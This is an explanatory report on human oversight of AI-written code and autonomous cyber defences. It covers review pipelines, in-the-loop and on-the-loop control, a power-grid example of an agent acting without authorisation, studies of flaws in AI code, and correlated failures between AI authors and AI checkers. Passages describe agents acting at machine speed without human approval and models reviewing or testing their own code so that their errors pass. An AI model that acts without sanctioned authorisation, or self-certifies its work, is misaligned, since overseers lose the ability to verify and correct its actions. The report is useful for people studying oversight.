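# Can people verify and stop AI-written code and AI-run cyber defences that act at machine speed?

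## What AI systems now write, decide and do in software and security

AI-written code is code that an AI model produced wholly or mainly, whether or not a person edited it afterwards. An automated defence is software that detects suspected attacks on computers and networks and acts on them, for instance by blocking a connection or suspending a user's account. Programming tools have completed lines of code for years, and antivirus programs have long removed files without a person's approval. In the 2020s, large language models (AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and code) began to do more of this work and to take more steps in a row before a person looks.

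Much of this happens at machine speed, meaning too fast for a person to judge each step before it takes effect. A single action may take only milliseconds. In other cases, a person may be able to follow any one step but not keep up with all of them, as when an AI system makes several hundred small edits in an afternoon.

### From a request to running code

Suppose an online shop wants its customers to be able to download old invoices. Someone writes down the request, usually as a short ticket in the team's tracking system. A careful request includes a specification, a statement of what the program should do that others can later check it against. In this case, the specification would be that customers can see every invoice on their own account and none from anyone else's. Many requests are vaguer. Mistakes are easiest to correct at this stage because there is nothing to undo yet.

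The ticket then goes to a coding agent, an AI system that writes code and runs commands, tests and deployments. The agent searches the shop's program for the parts that handle invoices and log-ins, edits the files, runs the result, reads the error messages and tries again. It normally works on a separate copy of the code, so its mistakes do not reach customers. A person can follow along, send corrections or end the session, and can set many of these tools to ask permission before they run certain commands.

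When the draft is ready, a server runs automated tests, small programs that feed the new code known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. The agent may well have written some of these tests itself. A failed test blocks the change automatically. People decide beforehand what the tests cover, or read the results afterwards.

The next step is the pull request, a proposed change to the code base submitted for review before it is merged. A reviewer sees the changed lines beside the old ones and can approve them, ask for changes or reject them. This is the main human check on most code, but teams can reduce the amount of human review. A second AI model can comment before any person does, and a team can let minor changes through if they pass the tests, with no other review.

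Deployment puts the new version on the machines that customers use. A cautious team releases it to a small share of customers first and watches for errors. If something goes wrong, the team can do a rollback, which returns the system to its state before a change or action. A rollback is often quick, but it can't undo effects outside the system. If the faulty version showed one customer another customer's invoices, that customer will still have seen them after the team restores the old code.

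### From an alert to containment

Suppose somebody logs in at three in the morning with the password of an accountant at the same company, from a country where the company has no staff, and the accountant's laptop starts copying thousands of files. Monitoring software records these events, compares them with rules or with a learned model of normal behaviour, and raises an alert. Nobody judges individual events at this stage because there are too many. People choose beforehand what the software records and how unusual an event has to be to trigger an alert.

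The alert goes to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems and responds to alerts. An analyst there, or an AI model, has to judge whether this is an attack. Security teams call this sorting of alerts triage. If the accountant is travelling and has a deadline, the alert is a false positive, which means the defence has classified legitimate activity as an attack. An analyst who has time can ring the accountant or check which files are moving and where to.

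If the accountant's activity is judged suspicious, the next step is containment, a defensive action that restricts a suspected attacker, such as cutting the laptop off from the network or suspending the account. A person *in the loop* approves each action beforehand, so the software prepares to isolate the laptop and waits. A person *on the loop* watches actions as they happen and can intervene, so the laptop goes offline at once and the analyst may reconnect it. Being on the loop gives the analyst less control than the term suggests, because an analyst who sees the notice after the laptop has gone offline can only reverse the action. Some organisations also decide in advance which actions the software may take without asking.

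Afterwards the team restores what it can and tries to establish which component, decision or person caused the failure, a task called failure attribution. (Security specialists also use "attribution" to mean identifying an attacker.) If the accountant was innocent and missed the deadline, the fault could lie with the threshold, the model that judged the alert, the manager who let the software act alone, or an analyst who did not look.

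Delay does more harm with security alerts than with pull requests. If a pull request waits until morning, the shop only goes another day without downloadable invoices, but if an alert waits, a real intruder has all night to act. A patch, a code change meant to remove a vulnerability or other defect, needs the same review as any other code, but any vulnerability it fixes stays open during the review.

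### Whether it is right, and whether anyone can stop it

Human oversight covers two questions that people often treat as one: whether what the machine produced or did is right (verification), and whether a person can halt or undo it in time (intervention).

People may be able to stop an action but fail to see that it is wrong, or may verify it too late to prevent harm. The reviewer of the invoice page can stop the change and has as much time as the team allows, but may approve it because the flaw is hard to see. In the laptop case, the analyst can establish with near certainty by nine o'clock that the accountant was at work, but that is too late for the accountant's eight o'clock deadline.

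Checking an action beforehand and being able to reverse it can, to some extent, make up for each other. A team that can reverse any change within a minute can live with weaker checks, but a team about to permanently delete customer records has to be right the first time. How much checking is enough therefore depends on the action as well as on how reliable the AI system is.

### Fixed rules and agents

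Older automated defences follow fixed rules, such as locking an account after ten failed log-ins in a minute. An engineer writes the rule, somebody approves it, and the software takes the same action whenever the condition is met. Security teams combine these rules into playbooks, which security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platforms run across many systems. An AI agent instead chooses from a set of permitted actions according to the situation.

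*Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026), a policy paper in the Canadian series Balsillie Papers, defines agentic cyber defence by where the authority to decide lies, whatever the underlying technique. A defence is agentic when its designers leave the choice of response to it and it acts without a person's authorisation at that moment. People have approved the design and the constraints, but no individual response. Under this definition, software that isolates a computer by following a playbook is not agentic, however fast it is, and neither is a platform that asks for confirmation.

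An auditor can work out what a fixed rule will do in a given case, at least when there are few rules. With an agent, the auditor can read the list of permitted actions but cannot tell from it which one the agent will take. Yazdinejad and colleagues conclude that people will mostly have to reconstruct an agent's reasoning afterwards, from logs and records of the model's state.

They illustrate the difference with a stylised example from a power grid. A defence system monitoring a substation detects what look like malicious commands to the protection relays, the devices that disconnect equipment when a fault occurs. It rates the threat as high-confidence and, within milliseconds, isolates the affected parts of the network, reroutes control traffic, blocks suspicious outside sources and sets up decoys. No operator approves these actions as they happen, whereas the older procedure of notifying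 people and getting a decision takes minutes to hours. They write that in current practice such a system would typically act only on the network, and safety policies would forbid it to alter the relays' protective logic or switch physical equipment without human authorisation.

Autonomy comes in degrees, of course. Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, use a scale of five levels:

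| Level | What the system does | Security risk, in the survey's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives one response to one request | Minimal |
| 1 | Follows explicit instructions, one step at a time | Low |
| 2 | Uses tools according to preset logic | Moderate |
| 3 | Plans, acts and revises with little oversight | High |
| 4 | Plans, acts and learns continuously | Very high, and hard to audit |

The survey also describes how agents change monitoring, the stage before containment. Conventional monitoring compares fixed streams of data with fixed thresholds. An agent can remember earlier events, widen the search to related users and machines, and fetch more logs when something looks odd. In the laptop case, two simple rules might raise separate alerts for the log-in and the copying. An agent could connect them, then check whether other accounts had log-ins from the same place.

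Some designs mix the two approaches. In Argos, one of the systems in the survey, a language model writes detection rules that people can read, which makes them easier to audit. However, Argos detects and explains anomalies but does not act against them.

### How far automation has gone by late 2026

Yazdinejad and colleagues distinguish three stages of automated cyber defence. Current systems run playbooks at machine speed. Emerging ones adapt their responses to context within narrow bounds. Fully agentic defences, which select responses on their own, remain "largely conceptual or early stage". In their July 2026 paper, which is conceptual and does not count deployments, they judge that safety requirements, human oversight and predefined rules still tightly constrain most real deployments, especially in critical infrastructure. This seems plausible for power grids. Ordinary office networks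 may well be further along, since a mistaken block there does less harm, but this is a guess.

Evidence of AI use is better for triage than for containment. Lazer and colleagues name commercial assistants, such as Microsoft Security Copilot, that help analysts sort reports of fraudulent emails and respond to incidents. They attribute the rapid adoption of such tools to operational pressure and a worldwide shortage of almost four million security workers. The small news site Claw Times quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as writing that agents in the company's security operations centre automatically triage "tens of thousands of unstructured threat reports each month". That figure covers only triage, which comes before containment, so it doesn't show how often an AI model itself cuts anyone off.

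AI models also write patches. Google says its Gemini 4 Argon model can find and fix critical software flaws, as Zorz reported in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026). Google first gave the model to defenders it trusts, without the usual restrictions on cybersecurity work, and delayed access for other developers, businesses and consumers.

For ordinary code the figures are much larger, although companies do not all measure the same thing. At Google, AI generated 25 per cent of new code in October 2024, 50 per cent by autumn 2025 and 75 per cent by the time The Decoder published *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Google says human developers review that code. Snap, the maker of Snapchat, puts its share at 65 per cent or more, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. The same article cites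 internal Meta documents that set a target for some teams, under which 65 per cent of engineers would write over three quarters of their committed code with AI in the first half of 2026. Meeting such a target would not necessarily improve the code.

These percentages don't measure how much work people still do. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave a closer measure in October 2026, when it reported that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) accordingly finds that AI is automating some components of AI research while "humans remain involved", and that the research has not significantly accelerated from end to end.

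*AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), published on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that AI carried out 91.3 per cent of the laboratory's code changes as of September. Only 11.9 per cent of merge requests (another name for pull requests) were fully autonomous, defined as fewer than three rounds of human instruction. In the other 88.1 per cent, people set the direction, corrected the work over several rounds or rewrote core modules by hand.

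That threshold means the figure could overstate or understate how much the AI did alone. A change counts as autonomous even if an engineer gave two instructions, while one that took three brief instructions is grouped with changes where the engineer rewrote the central part. The figure also measures only help during the writing, not how carefully anyone read the finished code before merging it.

In an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term here refers to AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors. His statement is somewhat at odds with the October finding of no significant acceleration and may reflect a change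 since then, but both describe people and AI systems working together rather than a laboratory that runs without people.

OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Even if its researchers did nothing but supervise, each agent-workday would get a little over two and a half hours of a person's attention. As recently as June 2026, the agents' total was still below the humans'. By mid-August, the median researcher with coding agents was using more than $600 worth of computation a day at OpenAI's list prices, and researchers at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. A growing number of researchers run four or more agents at once.

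## How AI-written code goes wrong

Nearly all the code current AI models write runs, so its errors rarely show the first time someone tries the program. The security company Veracode regularly gives models small programming tasks and checks the results for flaws. In *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), it reports that close to 100 per cent of the programs were valid code, but about 44 per cent contained a security flaw.

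### Common errors

People make the same kinds of mistakes as AI. In *Our new report* (2025), CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, compared pull requests written with and without AI and listed no type of error that only AI made.

Models often write code that works only in the obvious case. Suppose the online shop wants to show each product's average rating, and a model writes a function that adds up the ratings and divides by how many there are. A test with three ratings passes, but when the shop adds a product that nobody has rated, the function tries to divide by zero and the page crashes.

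Missing permission checks are just as easy to overlook. The shop's invoice page might check that a customer has logged in but not that the invoice belongs to that customer. Customers who click on their own invoices get the right ones, so the page seems to work. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, an online list of vulnerabilities traced to AI-written code, includes a related mistake in OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant. Its owner could restrict one messaging channel to a list of permitted users, but if the list was empty, OpenClaw let everyone in instead of nobody.

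Code can also rest on a wrong assumption about another system. If a checkout program sends the number 20 to a payment service that counts in cents, the customer pays 20 cents for a 20-euro book. Other assumptions are true now but could become false. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, describes a line of code on the developer's own website, built with an AI coding tool, that puts search results on the page without making the text safe. According to a comment beside it, the search library already does this. The line is fine as long as somebody else's library keeps doing so, and Vonk notes that none of Veracode's tests would catch such an assumption.

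Models sometimes write code that relies on software packages that don't exist. Packages are ready-made components that most programs install from public collections. A model asked to write a program that works out delivery dates might include a package for Dutch public holidays under a plausible name that nobody has used. Usually the installation fails and the developer notices at once. The mistake is more serious if someone has since published a package under that name, because the installation then succeeds and the program runs a stranger's code.

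Finally, some code works but nobody understands it. A model might write 300 lines that calculate shipping costs correctly. A year later the carrier raises its prices, and no one on the team can tell which numbers in the code are prices and which are weight limits or island surcharges. Mark Williamson, chief technology officer of the debugging company Undo, warns that engineers who maintain code an agent produced in seconds may never know it as well as earlier engineers knew the code they wrote themselves (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *AI code causes real world production outages*).

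### Where the errors come from

Models learn to program largely from public code, and much of that code is old or careless. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, cites an analysis of some 331,000 programs that nine models wrote in the language C. At least 62 per cent were vulnerable. The models had nearly the same rates and made broadly the same errors, which is what one would expect if the errors come from training material that the models share. (The 62 per cent does not carry over to other languages. C leaves programmers to manage the computer's memory themselves, so unsafe programs are unusually easy to write in it.)

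Requests are also incomplete. Someone who asks for the invoice page may not say that customers must not see each other's invoices, because any colleague would take that for granted. The model may add the rule anyway, or it may produce the most common version of such a page, which could lack the check because example code often leaves out permission checks to stay short.

Even a careful request omits most of what an experienced engineer knows about the system. CodeRabbit attributes many of the errors it found to this gap, saying that models pick up patterns in code but miss the business rules that senior engineers know. Stokel-Walker describes the same difficulty in old company software, where parts depend on each other in undocumented ways that only a few people remember. The explanation is plausible, but CodeRabbit offers it as an interpretation. Testing it would mean giving a model the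 missing facts and counting the errors again.

### Security flaws on set tasks

In 2021, Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, one of the first widely used AI coding assistants, on tasks based on a list of the most dangerous software weaknesses. According to Ghanem's summary, about 40 per cent of the resulting programs had exploitable vulnerabilities. The researchers chose tasks in which such flaws were likely, so the figure does not apply to all AI-written code, though people still quote it as if it did. No human programmers did the same tasks, so the study cannot show whether Copilot was worse than people.

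Perry and colleagues made that kind of comparison in a controlled experiment in 2022. Participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. The models in both studies are long obsolete, but the overconfidence may well persist, since newer models write code that looks better and gives readers less reason to doubt it.

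Veracode's series of tests, which began in July 2025, tracks how often AI models write code with security flaws. Each task asks for code in Python, C#, JavaScript or Java that could contain one of four kinds of flaw. The request does not mention security, and Veracode then checks whether the code has the flaw. In the 2025 edition, 45 per cent of the generated code did. A year later, after four rounds of testing and more than 100 models, the average was still 44 per cent.

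In October 2026 Veracode reported its first real improvement. The average pass rate rose from 56 to 62 per cent, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol shared first place with 73 per cent. Vonk sets out the results by type of flaw:

| Type of flaw | What goes wrong | Passed, July 2026 | Passed, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | The code protects data with an outdated method | 87% | 87.4% |
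| SQL injection | A user's text can reach the database as a command | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | A user's text can reach a web page as code | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | A user's text reaches the log file unfiltered | 12% | 12.6% |

Only the scores for cross-site scripting improved noticeably. Vonk says this is because the fix is almost always the same small pattern, which modern web frameworks apply by default, so a model that has seen enough recent code tends to copy the safe version. Log injection has no standard fix. The programmer has to trace text from where the user typed it, through several functions and perhaps a database, to the log file. Scores for log injection have stayed around 12 per cent in every round.

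This only partly fits the idea that models lack context. If missing context were the whole problem, models should do well on cross-site scripting tasks, where one safe function is usually enough, but they fail more than four fifths of them. Old coding habits in the training data probably explain more of that failure. Chris Wysopal, Veracode's co-founder, does not think the October gain proves that models have learned to track which inputs come from users.

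The six-point rise is also hard to reconcile with Veracode's breakdown. Vonk averaged the 18 models' scores and got the published figure of 62 per cent, but the scores for the four types of flaw average only 50.4 per cent and those for the four languages 52.9. The July scores by type average about 49, so on that measure the improvement is roughly one point. Different weights could explain why the averages differ. Veracode also tested 11 models in July and 18 in October, so part of the rise may come from the addition of stronger models.

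The record top score is doubtful too. Veracode (2026) announced that a score of 73 per cent broke a "previous high of 68%", the best score in July. But Veracode (2025) had reported 72 per cent for GPT-5 Mini the previous autumn, on a test with 80 tasks, where one percentage point is less than a single task.

Newer models have therefore improved less at writing secure code than their general progress would suggest. In July, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, avoided the flaw in 56 per cent of their answers, against 51 per cent for other models. Models made specially for coding did no better than general ones (51 against 52 per cent). Java remains by far the worst language, at 31 per cent in October. The best model writes noticeably safer code than the worst, which scored about 44 per cent, but more than a quarter of the best model's answers still have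 the flaw.

All these results are for models working on their own. A coding agent can also run a security scanner, read the warnings and correct its code, and a careful team will tell it to do so. Veracode measures the code a model writes when nobody asks for security. Many people use these tools that way, but the tests don't measure the code a well-organised team would end up with. Veracode also sells scanners, and Vonk points out that the company's October post recommends a mid-priced model with its scanner over a top model without one.

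### Errors in real pull requests

CodeRabbit used its own tool to review 470 pull requests from open-source projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Of these, 320 were co-written with AI and 150 were apparently written by people alone. The tool found an average of 10.83 issues in each AI-assisted pull request and 6.45 in each human one, a ratio of about 1.7.

The ratio varied by type of problem. Problems of logic and correctness were 75 per cent more common with AI, and gaps in error handling, such as the missing case for a product without ratings, were nearly twice as common. Unnecessary reading and writing of data was about eight times as common, though such performance problems were few overall. Readability problems were more than three times as common, so part of the higher total comes from code that works but is unpleasant to read. CodeRabbit's headline figure for security is "up to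 2.74×". This must be the highest ratio for any one kind of security problem, because Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts* gives about 1.5 for security issues as a whole. Human-written code had more spelling errors and was slightly harder to test.

CodeRabbit also concludes that severity rises with AI. Help Net Security reports 341 critical and 447 major issues per 100 pull requests with AI, compared with 240 and 257 without. Serious issues are therefore more frequent with AI, but they are not a larger share of the total, at about 73 per cent of the issues in AI-assisted pull requests and 77 per cent in human ones. An average of 2.4 critical issues in each human pull request is surprisingly high. The projects may be in very poor condition, but it seems likelier that the tool labels too many issues as critical. CodeRabbit sells this tool as a remedy for the problems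 it counts, so it would help to know how many of the issues an independent programmer would confirm.

Even if every issue is real, the comparison is limited because the tool counted issues per pull request, and a longer change has more room for them. If the AI-assisted changes were on average 1.7 times as long, both groups would have the same number of issues per line, and AI would have produced more code rather than worse code. That distinction matters for judging whether a model programs as well as a person, though it may not matter to a team that has to review and repair each change.

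The two groups also did different tasks. Developers may give AI routine work, which would make it look better than it is, or big new features, where anyone would make more mistakes.

CodeRabbit searched for signs of AI co-authorship and treated every pull request without them as human, and it says it cannot guarantee those labels are correct. If AI does add errors, hidden AI use in the human group would make the measured difference too small. However, developers who leave such signs in their work may differ from those who remove them. If they are less experienced, for instance, some of the extra issues would be due to the developer. The direction of the overall bias is therefore unclear. Some excess seems likely to remain in a fairer test, since so many types of error were more common in the AI group, but 1.7 is not a reliable estimate of its size.

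### Vulnerabilities in released software

Some flaws survive review and reach the public. When someone reports one, it may get an entry in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the standard public catalogue. Researchers at Georgia Tech's Systems Software & Security Lab try to identify which of these flaws came from AI-written code. AppSec Labs explains that they trace a flaw through the program's version history to the change that introduced it, then check that change for more than 15 signs of AI tools, such as a bot's email address or a line naming an AI as co-author.

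Security researchers found 78 vulnerabilities in AI-generated code between May 2025 and 24 March 2026, 43 rated high or critical. Most date from 2026, with six in January, 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*.

The true number is almost certainly higher. Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, estimates in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that it is five to ten times the detected number. OpenClaw has more than 300 security advisories and seems to be largely AI-written, but most traces of AI are gone from its code, and the team could confirm only about 20 cases. The multiplier is a guess based on projects like OpenClaw, and it could be quite different for software whose developers used less AI or hid it less.

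The count cannot establish whether AI-written code is more dangerous than other code. Dividing 78 by the 46,831 advisories the researchers had scanned by late March would not show that AI causes very few vulnerabilities, because only 24 per cent of the advisories came with a fix, which the researchers presumably need to identify the faulty lines. Zhao stresses that the remaining cases are not proof of human authorship. A comparison would also require an estimate of how much of the world's code AI wrote in the same period.

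The steep rise in early 2026 could likewise reflect worse code, more AI-written code, better detection or close attention to a few popular projects. Five of the ten latest entries on the Georgia Tech list concern one project, OpenClaw.

AI models also help count the flaws in AI-written code. The Georgia Tech list names GPT-5.4 as the verifier of all ten of those entries. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026), several AI agents audit the code of real applications before a validation step. ("Vibe coding" means describing to an AI what a program should do and accepting the code largely unread.) If the model that checks the code tends to overlook the same flaws as the model that wrote it, these counts will be too low.

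### Failures after release

The longest-running evidence on what happens in practice comes from DORA, Google's research programme on how organisations build and release software. *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) draws on a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals and more than 100 hours of qualitative material. DORA looks at throughput, roughly how fast changes reach users, and stability, roughly how rarely those changes fail or need repair.

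Encore's *State of AI Native Delivery 2026* (2026) reports that in 2024, each 25 per cent increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 1.5 per cent drop in throughput and a 7.2 per cent drop in stability. By 2025, higher adoption was associated with higher throughput but still with lower stability. Nathen Harvey of DORA told TechTarget it was no surprise that throughput improved first, because there is always pressure to move faster and stability "kind of comes second".

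Google Cloud (2025) explains the finding by arguing that AI speeds up coding, and that the larger number of changes leads to instability without strong automated tests and quick feedback. This explanation doesn't require the code itself to be worse. More changes would not by themselves raise the share that fail, but they could overload the people and tests meant to catch mistakes. Teams with fast feedback and systems made of loosely connected parts did benefit from AI.

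DORA's data come from survey answers. Its statistical model compares people with similar traits, environments and processes, which is better than comparing averages but can't rule out that firms under pressure both adopt AI faster and release code more carelessly.

Counts of incidents per pull request help separate the effect of more code from that of worse code. CodeRabbit quotes a report in which pull requests per author rose by 20 per cent in a year and incidents per pull request by 23.5 per cent. Together these make about 48 per cent more incidents per author, and the two rises contribute about equally. The rise in incidents per pull request may reflect tired reviewers as well as worse code. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a blog post about DORA's 2026 report on the financial return from AI, gives a much larger rise of 242 per cent in incidents per pull request, and a rise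 of nearly 60 per cent in monthly incidents. Both can be true of the same teams only if those teams more than halved their number of pull requests, but the post describes teams that produce more. According to the post, the share of changes that fail rises only from 5 to 6 per cent in DORA's model.

Newer data show some signs of improvement. CircleCI, which runs automated tests and releases for software teams, analysed more than 22 million of its customers' workflows from August 2026. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, published in its newsletter, Confident Commit (2026), reports that the success rate on main branches, the shared versions of the code that teams release from, has recovered from a five-year low. Teams also repair broken main branches sooner. These findings come from logs, so they are more trustworthy than a survey on this point. However, a successful workflow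 only means that the code passed the team's tests, and the invoice page with the missing permission check might pass those too.

Surveys in which managers blame AI for outages are weaker evidence. Undo, a debugging company, paid the research firm Coleman Parkes to run the best-known recent one, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026). In July and August 2026, Coleman Parkes surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies with complex, critical software. Stokel-Walker reports that 81 per cent said their organisation had, in the previous six months, had an incident or outage linked to its use of AI coding tools.

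This measures what managers believe. Large companies have outages regularly, and where AI helps to write most changes, it will have played some part in most failures, including those that would have happened anyway. Managers could also report a failure as "linked to" AI without anyone having traced its cause. The survey's estimate that 35 per cent of AI-generated code reaches production before the team fully understands it has a similar problem, because managers can hardly know this about code they did not write or review. They also estimated that their engineers spend 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 producing code. Undo sells debugging tools, so it benefits if readers find those hours alarming.

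## Testing and reviewing AI-written code

A flaw in AI-written code reaches customers only if every check misses it. Most teams use some mix of automated tests, static analysis (software that inspects code without running it), review by a person and review by an AI model. How much another check helps depends on how many flaws it catches that the others miss.

### What each check catches

Tests catch a mistake when somebody has thought of an input that triggers it. A test with an unrated product would have exposed the crash in the shop's average-rating function. Programmers measure the thoroughness of tests mainly by coverage, the share of the code that runs during the tests, and by mutation score, the share of small, planted errors that make at least one test fail. Neither measure helps much in finding missing code. If the invoice page has no permission check, the tests can still run every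 line of it and reach 100 per cent coverage.

Static analysers look for patterns of known mistakes, such as putting a user's text straight into a database command. They apply the same rules to every file and do not depend on what an AI model has learned to treat as normal code. Ghanem therefore counts them as an independent check for the kinds of flaw they cover, along with machine-checked proofs and fuzzers, which feed a program large numbers of odd inputs to make it crash. But these checks cover only a narrow range of flaws. No general-purpose analyser has a rule about which customers of an online shop may read which invoices, because that depends on the shop's own policy. A fuzzer that looks for crashes will also miss a page that shows a customer someone else's address without crashing.

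A human reviewer can notice that the ticket is wrong, or that it leaves out something everyone in the company takes for granted. Reviewers now seem to spend more of their effort on such problems. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed another 2,590. Of the 322 who compared reviewing today with reviewing before AI-assisted writing, 71 per cent said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14 per cent disagreed. The interviews suggest this is because AI tools fix many small errors before review, and because reviewers with too much to read have to leave the small errors to somebody else. Code authors also discuss designs less in advance than they used to (44 per cent agreed, 20 per cent disagreed), so the reviewer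 may be the first person besides the author to think about the design.

An AI reviewer can read a long change in minutes and comment on logic that no analyser has a rule for, but its reliability is harder to judge. Ghanem cites a study by Ullah and colleagues in which GPT-4 judged whether code was vulnerable. Trivial renaming changed its verdict in about one case in six, and adding unrelated library functions changed it in one in four. In another study, by Ding and colleagues, a model's score on a popular vulnerability benchmark fell from 68 per cent to about 3 per cent after the researchers removed duplicated and mislabelled examples. Current models are far better, so these numbers are out of date, but the second result is still a good reason to ask how a vendor measured its advertised catch rate.

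### Tests by the code's own author

Suppose a shop writes a ticket for free shipping on orders over 50 euros, meaning the amount the customer pays after any discount. A customer buys 60 euros' worth of books with a 20 per cent discount code, which brings the total down to 48 euros, so the order should not ship free. The model writes code that uses the amount before the discount, then writes a test that expects this order to ship free, so the test passes even though the code is wrong.

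Such a test would catch some errors, such as the model writing 500 instead of 50. But the test's expected result comes from the same misreading as the code, so it can only confirm that the program matches that misreading. Ghanem argues that test suites in general need a source for the right answer other than whoever wrote the code. Human programmers who test their own work have the same problem, but with AI the code, the tests and the review comments may all come from one model in one afternoon.

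Having AI agents review their own code seems to be common. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by the industry site LeadDev. Of those surveyed, 47 per cent said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote, and only 14 per cent said they had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. CodeRabbit, which sells a separate AI reviewer, sponsored the survey and would benefit if the first figure worried people. That figure also combines quite different ways of reviewing code. An agent that reviews its work in a fresh session, with only the ticket and the finished code, may correctly read a requirement it misread the first time, but it will still have whatever general habits it had when it wrote the code.

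The remedy is to get the expected results from a source other than the model that wrote the code. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) did this for programming-contest problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. A model that was not among those being tested proposed the inputs, and solutions written by people supplied the correct outputs. The resulting tests ran 96.7 per cent of the lines in the human solutions and detected 86.1 per cent of the planted errors. Some planted errors make no difference to what a program does, so no test could detect them. An ordinary company has no human solution to compare against, but someone who knows the shipping policy can write down three or four example orders, with the expected result for each, before the agent starts.

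### Why the checks miss more together than separately

Multiplying the rate at which an AI model introduces flaws by the rate at which a check misses them usually underestimates how many flaws escape. For example, if the AI model introduces a flaw in 20 per cent of its tasks and the check misses 40 per cent of flaws, this method gives an estimate of 8 per cent of tasks. Ghanem shows why such estimates are usually too low, using a model in the tradition of Eckhardt and Lee, who studied software failures in the 1980s.

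Let *b(x)* be the chance that the AI writes a flaw when it does task *x*, and *t(x)* the chance that the check misses that flaw. On any one task, a flaw escapes with probability *b(x)* times *t(x)*. Averaged over all the tasks the team gets, with E standing for the average, this comes to

escape rate = E[*b* × *t*] = E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*).

The first term on the right is the product people might be tempted to use on its own. The second, the covariance, is positive if the check tends to miss mistakes on the same tasks where the AI tends to make them.

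Here is an example with invented numbers, for 1,000 tasks of which half are easy and half are hard:

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Chance of a flaw, *b* | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Chance that the check misses it, *t* | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Expected flaws | 10 | 190 | 200 |
| Expected flaws that escape | 0.5 | 142.5 | 143 |

The averages are still 20 and 40 per cent, but flaws escape in 14.3 per cent of tasks instead of 8. The covariance accounts for the other 6.3 points. Nearly all the flaws are in the hard tasks, where the check misses three quarters of them, so its good record on easy tasks hardly matters. A better tool that caught every flaw in the easy tasks would cut the miss rate there by five points and the average miss rate from 40 to 37.5 per cent, but it would stop only half a flaw more per 1,000 tasks. Cutting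 the miss rate on the hard tasks by five points would stop nine or ten more.

The covariance can also be negative. If the check instead misses 75 per cent of flaws in easy tasks and 5 per cent in hard ones, only 17 flaws escape, although the average miss rate is still 40 per cent. A team choosing a second reviewer may therefore do better with one that has a mediocre overall score but is good at catching the flaws the first tends to miss.

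Ghanem argues that if AI models share training data, a common ancestor or a developer, their failures will have a larger covariance than task difficulty alone would produce. A model that has learned from thousands of examples that a page without a permission check looks normal will tend to write such pages and tend not to object to them in review. Standards for independent verification require the people who check a system to have separate management, money and technical staff from those who built it, but two companies can meet these requirements and still license the same model.

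Researchers can measure whether this happens by dividing the share of the AI's own flaws that the check misses by the share it misses among flaws planted independently. A result of 1 means that the AI and the check fail independently. In the example above, the check misses 71.5 per cent of the AI's own flaws and 40 per cent of flaws planted evenly across the tasks, so the result is about 1.8. Ghanem recommends calculating a separate figure for each kind of flaw, since a check may be independent of the model on memory errors but not on permissions, and repeating the measurement whenever either model changes. This is still a proposal, and no one has measured the effect across the writing, defending and testing of the same software.

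The formula also assumes that, for a given task, the AI's mistake and the check's mistake are independent. They aren't in the free-shipping example, because the model writes the same misreading into both the code and the test. In such cases, the real escape rate would be higher than the formula gives.

### Many versions of one program

Much of the evidence on shared errors comes from N-version programming, a technique engineers devised in the 1970s for software that must not fail. Several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run on every input, and the system uses the output that most of them produce. If the versions fail rarely and independently, the majority will almost never be wrong.

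In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 programmers from two universities each write a program that decides from radar points whether to launch a missile interceptor. On a million random inputs, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with the original specification and AI agents in place of students. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, which made 69 attempts, and kept the 48 programs that passed 200 preliminary tests. Of these, 27 made no mistakes on a million further inputs. Two or more programs were wrong on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. The gap was much wider within a single language. The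 13 Pascal programs shared 419 failures, compared with fewer than three expected.

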